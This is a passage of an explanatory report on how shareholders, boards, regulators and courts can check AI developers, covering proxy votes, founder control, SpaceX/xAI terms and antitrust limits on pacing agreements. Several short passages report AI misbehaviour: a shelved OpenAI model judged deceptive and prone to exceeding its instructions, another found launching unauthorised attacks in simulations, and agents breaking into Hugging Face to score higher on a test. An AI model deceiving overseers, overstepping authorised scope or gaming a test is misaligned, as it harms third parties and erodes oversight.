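The filers come from both ends of American politics. Arjuna is an activist investor with social and environmental aims, and Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, presented its Microsoft proposal (Fortune, 2024). Arjuna also led similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, which failed too. The NLPC is a conservative group. In 2025 it joined Inspire and SHARE in asking Alphabet for reports on AI's risks to public welfare, free speech and human rights, but shareholders rejected all three proposals (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025)).

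Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). But resubmitted proposals got almost as much support as before. The data proposal at Alphabet got 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026. Support for a request that Amazon explain how it would meet its climate targets despite AI's growing demand for energy went from 20.1% to 18.4%. Newer proposals with very little support help explain the lower average, such as one for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, which got 0.001% of votes.

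No shareholder in the table asked a company to delay releasing a model or to prove that it was safe, so the boards could have agreed to every request and still released the same models on the same dates.

### What independent shareholders wanted

Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, so the estimate for its data proposal takes three steps:

1. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes for, against or in abstention.
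2. Assume that holders of all 8,358 million Class B votes opposed the proposal. Removing them leaves 4,013 million.
3. The proposal got 1,511 million votes, and 1,511 ÷ 4,013 is about 38%.

Some Class B holders are not founders. Removing only Page and Brin's votes, about 7,474 million, leaves 4,897 million and puts support at 31%.

The calculation for Meta is rougher. Zuckerberg had 60.8% of all votes, and MarketBeat's *Meta Shareholders Reject Investor Proposals as Zuckerberg Pushes AI Strategy* put the voting power represented at the meeting at just over 92%, which leaves about 31.2% for the other shareholders represented. The 10.2% support listed in *Meta AGM Results* equals about 9.4% of all votes, or about 30% of those shareholders' votes. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because brokers can't vote on such proposals for clients who give no instructions.

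So about a third of independent votes favoured the NLPC's requests at all three companies, and the much lower official results at Alphabet and Meta mostly reflect the founders' votes. Support for the climate proposals followed the same pattern, with 18.4% at Amazon, where each share has one vote. At Alphabet and Meta, official support was about 7%, but the proposals won an estimated 23% and 20% of independent votes respectively.

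Independent shareholders were far more united against insiders' extra votes. A proposal for one vote per share got 31% support at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Without the insiders' votes, support would have been about 96% at Alphabet (79% if only Page's and Brin's votes are excluded) and 78% at Meta.

Extra votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. A company can generally leave a proposal off the ballot if it got less than 5% on its first vote, 15% on its second or 25% on its third. At Alphabet, if all Class B holders vote against a proposal, it needs 46% of the other votes to reach 15% and 77% to reach 25%. The data proposal fell short of 15% on its second vote, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027.

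### Large investors and proxy advisers

Big funds vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy recommendations from a proxy adviser. The two largest advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

Since 2025, Glass Lewis has told boards in its guidelines to understand the risks of the AI their companies use or develop. It may recommend votes against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. The policy therefore mostly applies after an accident, and only if the accident cost investors money. ISS judges AI proposals case by case and can oppose directors over any serious failure to oversee risk.

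Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, said in 2023 that it expects boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their companies use it and manage the risks to people as well as to the business. The fund and the British manager Legal & General both said before Apple's 2024 meeting that they would support the AFL-CIO's proposal. It received 37.5% of the vote, and their backing may have helped.

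The evidence that proxy advisers change votes is better. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found large differences in support between proposals that ISS backed and those it opposed, but investors may have noticed the same strengths and faults that ISS did. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016) avoided this problem in a study of votes on executive pay. They compared companies whose share returns fell just below ISS's cutoff for closer review with nearly identical companies just above it, and found that a negative recommendation cut support by about 25 percentage points. If ISS moved a quarter of Alphabet's non-Class B votes on an AI proposal, the official result would change by only about eight points.

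Evidence that this pressure changed a company's conduct is weak. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which met once that year, and its board cited the committee when it opposed SHARE's proposal the following spring. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with influencing the company, but the committee may have existed before SHARE filed. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI five months after the 2023 vote on misinformation, but it had promised one that July, before the vote.

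Glass Lewis interprets the low support for detailed AI governance proposals as a sign that investors still give boards a lot of discretion. Its influence may shrink because it plans to stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027.

### The SEC's retreat from proposals

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal could ask SEC staff whether they agreed that an exception applied. In November 2025 the staff stopped judging nearly all such requests, citing a backlog after the government shutdown, but still offered a letter of no objection to any company that stated it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. In August 2026 they stopped replying at all, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies still have to notify the SEC and follow the rule.

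Glass Lewis's figures for Amazon suggest that this matters. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, investors withdrew three, and four reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. An investor can go to court over an exclusion, but few will pay for a lawsuit to get a vote on a non-binding request. Most large technology companies did not take advantage like this. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal each year, and Meta tried to exclude none in 2026.

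On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, SEC chair Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the agency to decide what shareholders may vote on, and that states should compete to write sensible rules. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that the federal rule has held back the development of state law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC's Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Rulemaking* (2026) blames "special interests" for exploiting the rule at other shareholders' expense.

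James McRitchie, who sued Meta's directors over harm to diversified investors, is a leading opponent. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) points out that the SEC put the savings at $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, and gave the benefits no dollar value. This is a strong reply on cost, since $49,000 is negligible for Alphabet, which earned $132 billion in 2025. McRitchie also cites research in which companies' shares rose by an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed, but this is weak evidence about proposals for AI reports, which most shareholders reject. Neither point answers the legal argument, which a court may have to settle.

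The SEC could vote on a final rule before most companies hold their 2027 meetings. If it abolishes Rule 14a-8, investors will depend on state law and on bylaws that boards can often rewrite. Investors could still send out their own voting materials at their own expense. But a second proposed change would let management cast other shareholders' votes on a proposal that isn't on the company's voting card, unless those shareholders ticked a box to stop it.

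### Records and lawsuits

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can inspect some of its records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. An inspection is often the first step towards a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. At an AI developer, the board's minutes might show whether directors discussed a failed safety test before they approved a release.

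Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally get only formal documents, such as minutes, papers that went to the board and annual accounts, mostly from the past three years. They have to describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail. They usually can't get emails or chat messages, although a court can order the company to produce equivalent records if it has no minutes. It is now more important for worried researchers to get their warnings into the board's papers, which shareholders can still request.

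The same law made it easier for directors and controlling shareholders to defend deals in which they have a conflict of interest. Suppose Anthropic agreed to buy a start-up that its founders owned. Under earlier case law, the founders could be made to prove in court that the price was fair unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders' votes had approved the deal. Now either approval is enough, unless the deal takes the company private. The law also defines control more narrowly. A shareholder without a majority needs at least a third of the votes, as well as power over management, to count as controlling. Page has 27.4% of Alphabet's votes, so he wouldn't qualify alone.

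Supporters said that boards needed predictable rules and that Delaware, which gets a large part of its budget from company fees, was losing companies. Elon Musk had moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package in January 2024. Pension funds and many law professors replied that the state was giving up shareholders' protections to keep a few powerful founders happy.

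Texas went further that spring with a law that, according to The Texas Lawbook, lets companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. Delaware has no such minimum for ordinary claims, though it does for claims about how a public benefit corporation's directors balance competing interests. The argument for a threshold is that derivative suits cost a company money, and a shareholder with a few shares and a lawyer willing to sue has little reason to care about that cost. But almost no investor owns 3% of a very large company.

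### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX is the clearest example. It bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Musk controlled both companies before the deal. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, describes Musk's powers over the combined company.

**Votes.** According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk will hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. He can already vote 1.3 billion restricted shares, which carry roughly a fifth of all votes but vest only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He owns nearly all of the Class B shares. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), overseers of public pension funds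 complained that he can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

**Proposals.** Under a Texas law that SpaceX adopted in its bylaws, an investor who makes a proposal must hold at least $1 million or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months before the meeting and until it ends. The investor must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so an investor can meet this condition only by asking Musk for his support.

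**Lawsuits.** SpaceX lets shareholders bring a derivative suit only if they hold at least 3% of its shares, the highest threshold it could set. That is about 392 million shares, worth $53 billion at the expected listing price of $135. Of the directors, officers and largest shareholders listed in the prospectus, only Musk and Antonio Gracias, a director whose investment firm has long backed SpaceX, have that many. Other shareholders can combine their holdings, but they would need a very large group.

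A group that reached 3% would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Directors who approved a dangerous but lawful xAI model after a careless review would almost certainly avoid liability.

Investors who say SpaceX misled them don't need a 3% stake to sue, but they have to go to the Texas Business Court or, if it can't take the case, to private arbitration in Houston. They give up the right to a jury trial and can't bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees. Someone who lost $5,000 would therefore have to sue alone, which is rarely worthwhile. SpaceX acknowledges that courts might refuse to enforce some of these terms.

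SpaceX argues that its takeover defences encourage bidders to negotiate and that the limits on lawsuits will make the law more consistent. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected that votes should match ownership so that boards answer to all shareholders. Investors could read the terms in advance and bought the shares anyway, perhaps because they were betting on Musk and wanted him in charge.

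A complete prospectus was especially important because the terms let buyers do so little after they bought. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX had left out the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026)).

### Selling shares

A SpaceX shareholder who loses faith in Musk can sell, but the sale transfers the shares to someone else without changing how much money SpaceX has. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have estimated that ethical investors who avoid a company's shares barely raise its cost of capital, because other investors will buy the shares at a slightly lower price. Sellers also give up their votes, possibly to people who care less about safety.

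Refusing to buy new shares could have more effect, because AI developers need so much outside money. If large investors had jointly refused to take part in Anthropic's listing without safety conditions, the company would have had to listen or find other buyers. But other buyers would probably not have been hard to find, since the shares closed about 7% above the listing price on their first Friday of trading.

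### Investors who are also suppliers

Seven companies privately bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed. Zinner notes that five of them, including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft, already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The new shares carry no general vote, and the suppliers have more leverage through their contracts than through their shares. The contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries release further payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent.

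The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. AMD paid $2.5 billion at the listing, and the rest still depends on those milestones, so Anthropic might get that money later if it slowed its expansion for safety reasons. Google had offered $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and half of that remains after its share purchase. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic and offers loans to help pay for it. If Anthropic took those loans, Broadcom would be a creditor as well as a shareholder, and creditors have to be paid before shareholders get anything.

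Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic. But chipmakers and cloud companies earn more when a developer trains larger models and serves more customers, so they have a reason to prefer faster development. For the same reason, they would be reluctant to cut off a good customer over a safety dispute.

Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to be consulted, some control or exclusivity, and access to sensitive technical and business information. Ordinary shareholders have none of these rights. The staff also found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services.

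Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers they finance. Google sells its own Gemini models, owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power. If Anthropic delayed a model, Google might lose money on its shares and cloud contracts but gain customers for Gemini. An outside shareholder who wanted Anthropic to slow down therefore couldn't assume that Google would support or oppose the delay.

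## When a board may slow or stop development

Nearly every board is free to hold back a dangerous model, but almost none is legally required to. The difference matters most when the danger is uncertain, waiting is expensive and a competitor is ready to go ahead.

### One hard case, four boards

Suppose a listed developer worth $1 trillion is about to release its next model. Its safety staff put the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe at 2%, and think six more months of work would cut it to 0.5%. Waiting would cost $20 billion, made up of $5 billion in postponed sales and $15 billion in lost business from customers who would move to a rival that refuses to wait. A catastrophe would destroy the company and cost everyone else $100 trillion.

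Waiting reduces the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. That saves shareholders an expected $15 billion (1.5% of $1 trillion), which is $5 billion less than waiting costs them. It saves everyone else an expected $1.5 trillion. Waiting still reduces the overall risk if the rival goes ahead. If the rival's model also carries a 2% risk, waiting lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 4% to 2.5%.

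All four boards below may wait. They differ in whether they have to, and in who can challenge or replace them.

| Board | Must it wait? | Who could sue the directors? | Who could remove them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | No, unless the release would break a law | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Holders of a majority of the votes |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | No, but it has to weigh the public's safety | The same, but only holders of 2% or $2 million of the shares can sue over the balance | The same, unless a special class elects the board |
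| PBC under a nonprofit, on OpenAI's terms | Probably, because only the mission counts | Shareholders as at any PBC; a state attorney general could also go to court | The nonprofit |
| Ordinary company with a controlling founder | No, unless the release would break a law | Any shareholder, unless the company has set a minimum stake | The founder |

The ordinary company's directors can delay releasing the model if they have a business reason worth about $5 billion, or half a percent of the company's value. Keeping the trust of large customers or avoiding new regulation could easily be worth that much. The directors can also release the model, and if they informed themselves first, shareholders who sued would almost certainly lose, even after a disaster. The most likely outcome is a compromise, such as a release to selected customers, because it brings in some sales and shows that the board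 responded to the warning.

The PBC's directors can openly accept the $5 billion loss for the public's sake. On these figures they should, since the public gains 300 times what shareholders lose. But they could probably also defend a release by arguing that the rival will launch anyway. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could ask a judge to stop the release, but would first have to find out about the 2%, which is in a confidential report.

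Under OpenAI's terms, directors may consider only the mission in matters of safety, so they could not take the $20 billion into account. They would have to delay the release unless they honestly believed that losing ground to the rival would do more harm than the delay would prevent. With these numbers, falling behind would have to raise the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to about 3.5%. The nonprofit's safety committee could also halt the release.

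A controlling founder is bound by the same law as an ordinary board but has much less to fear from shareholders. A founder with 13.6% of the equity, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, would lose less than $700 million by waiting and could ignore a falling share price for years. A company with such a founder could therefore stop development for longer than an ordinary one. It could also be the quickest to launch, because a founder who dismissed the 2% as guesswork could replace any directors who disagreed.

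### Where a duty to stop could come from

Directors' duty to stop a release is clearest when the release would be illegal, because directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. Suppose the company's published safety framework rules out a release if staff put the chance of catastrophe above 1%. California's SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so directors who knowingly approved a release above that limit would breach their duty of loyalty. But the company set the limit itself and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

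European rules have a similar weakness. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer goes ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it sets itself.

New York came closer to imposing a real duty. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the prohibition.

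### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a milder version of the hard case in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on September 28 the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

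Jain explained the decision publicly, but Sam Altman or his designated alternative had the formal authority to make it. There is no public sign that the safety committee had to step in.

OpenAI has not said how much scrapping Astra 6.1 cost. The news broke the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it probably lost some weeks of sales rather than the whole investment.

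The decision also left GPT-6 Astra on the market. Jackson points to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, published the same day, which found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it, because its competitors may have strong reasons to choose differently.

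OpenAI had already paused training once that summer, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough, and that frontier AI development as a whole needed predictable limits that outsiders could verify.

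### Anthropic delays its next training run

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

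After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Dario Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The company adopted them voluntarily and can therefore drop them.

Amodei announced the delay in a personal essay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions neither a board vote nor the trust. That is not irregular, because a chief executive can usually postpone a project without a vote, and the directors can overrule the decision. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected after reading the October registration statement, which suggested that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in but not slow down unless the whole industry did.

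정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, at $106.45. Caution can't explain the whole rise. The price had fallen below the $83 listing price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and technology shares rose generally. Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

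The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so low because research continues while the training run is on hold. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because six weeks is long enough for a developer to lose customers but does not stop anyone from finding better methods.

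The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by the offer and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

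### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

A board can also limit what customers do with a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Amodei announced in February 2026 that the company would not give way. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps its products out of military contracts.

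Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million, but its executives told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Any lost revenue has been hard to see in its results. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter.

Anthropic has won one ruling and lost another. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

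Anthropic's directors faced little risk under company law, because any board can turn down a contract whose terms it dislikes, and this one could cite both the company's purpose and its reputation with staff and customers. The government posed the greater danger. The majority of the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer's power to restrict or withdraw a model, which its board needs in an emergency, can therefore count against the developer as a supplier.

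### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do more than delay its own work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

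OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe enough, how likely it was to succeed and what counted as AGI. A developer that is falling behind has a strong incentive to conclude that the leader can't be trusted. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate for the other project in late 2026, but Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

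Hardly anyone could enforce the promise. Despite its name, the charter is a statement of principles, not the company's legal founding document. The promise isn't a contract either, because OpenAI didn't make it to a particular person in return for anything. A state attorney general could argue that OpenAI's mission required it to stop. OpenAI could reply that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, a point it made in its recent statement *People must remain in control of the future*.

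If the directors kept the promise, investors would have limited grounds for complaint. Under the structure in place until 2025, investors had agreed that the charter's principles took precedence over profit. Today, the directors could treat the decision as a safety matter, where only the mission counts. They would still owe shareholders an informed and honest decision, free of personal conflicts of interest such as a stake in the other project.

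The directors would also have to honour the company's contracts. Microsoft could go on using OpenAI's models until 2032, and suppliers would expect payment for computing power that OpenAI no longer needed. Handing over its most valuable technology might count as disposing of the company's main assets, which needs the Foundation's written approval and usually a shareholder vote. The directors could reduce the loss by asking for shares in the other project in return.

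In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a looser promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not give a test for that judgment or name anyone else who could make it.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

In the hard case, the company's directors lose most of the $20 billion because the rival won't wait. Suppose the rival is an identical company with the same choice. This table gives the value of each outcome to the first company's shareholders, compared with both companies launching:

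| In billions of dollars | Rival waits | Rival launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company waits | +10 | −5 |
| Company launches | +15 | 0 |

If both wait, neither loses customers, so each gives up $5 billion in postponed sales to avoid $15 billion in expected losses. If only one waits, the other takes $15 billion of its business. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which launching is worth $5 billion more to each whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both waited.

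Employees of the leading developers described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research.

A binding agreement between the two companies would solve the problem in the table, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, lets a company delay a model on its own but forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts normally condemn agreements to limit output regardless of the reasons for them. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project would raise the same problem if that project were its largest rival.

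Safety is a difficult defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous. A court might be more lenient towards a short pause to fix a specific fault, but no developer has tested this. Individuals who join a cartel risk up to ten years in prison, and customers can claim three times their losses. Directors may not knowingly break the law, so a board can't join a pause it knows is illegal, even if it thinks the cause is good.

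Developers can cooperate more safely by sharing safety research, developing testing standards through an open process and asking the Justice Department for its view before they act. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not bar competitors from jointly petitioning the government.

### The proposals of November 2026

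On November 30 Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. They would have to assess the risks before each major training run, submit their models to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a release or an internal training run. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days.

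That wait would probably delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the best earlier model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

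Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 that companies could easily game it and that it misses much of what makes models capable.

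This plan raises a more direct antitrust problem than Amodei's, because a private agreement among competitors to cap the quality of their products is hard to distinguish from a cartel. The developers would probably need the government to set the limits, or at least Congress to exempt them.

Critics think either plan would entrench the companies that proposed it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the same objection to the employees' letter, along with the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The prisoner's dilemma is a fair answer to the second complaint but not to the first, because a $50 million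 testing programme would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

Some details of Amodei's plan weaken the objection. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from lawsuits. Companies only trying to protect themselves would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also burden the leader most, since it would have to keep the best model out of its own research.

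A limit on capability is more worrying because companies that were behind could catch up with the leaders but could not overtake them by building something better. The leaders would also keep their customers, data centres and contracts. Customers could challenge such a limit under antitrust law if the developers agreed on it privately, but not if Congress wrote it into a statute.
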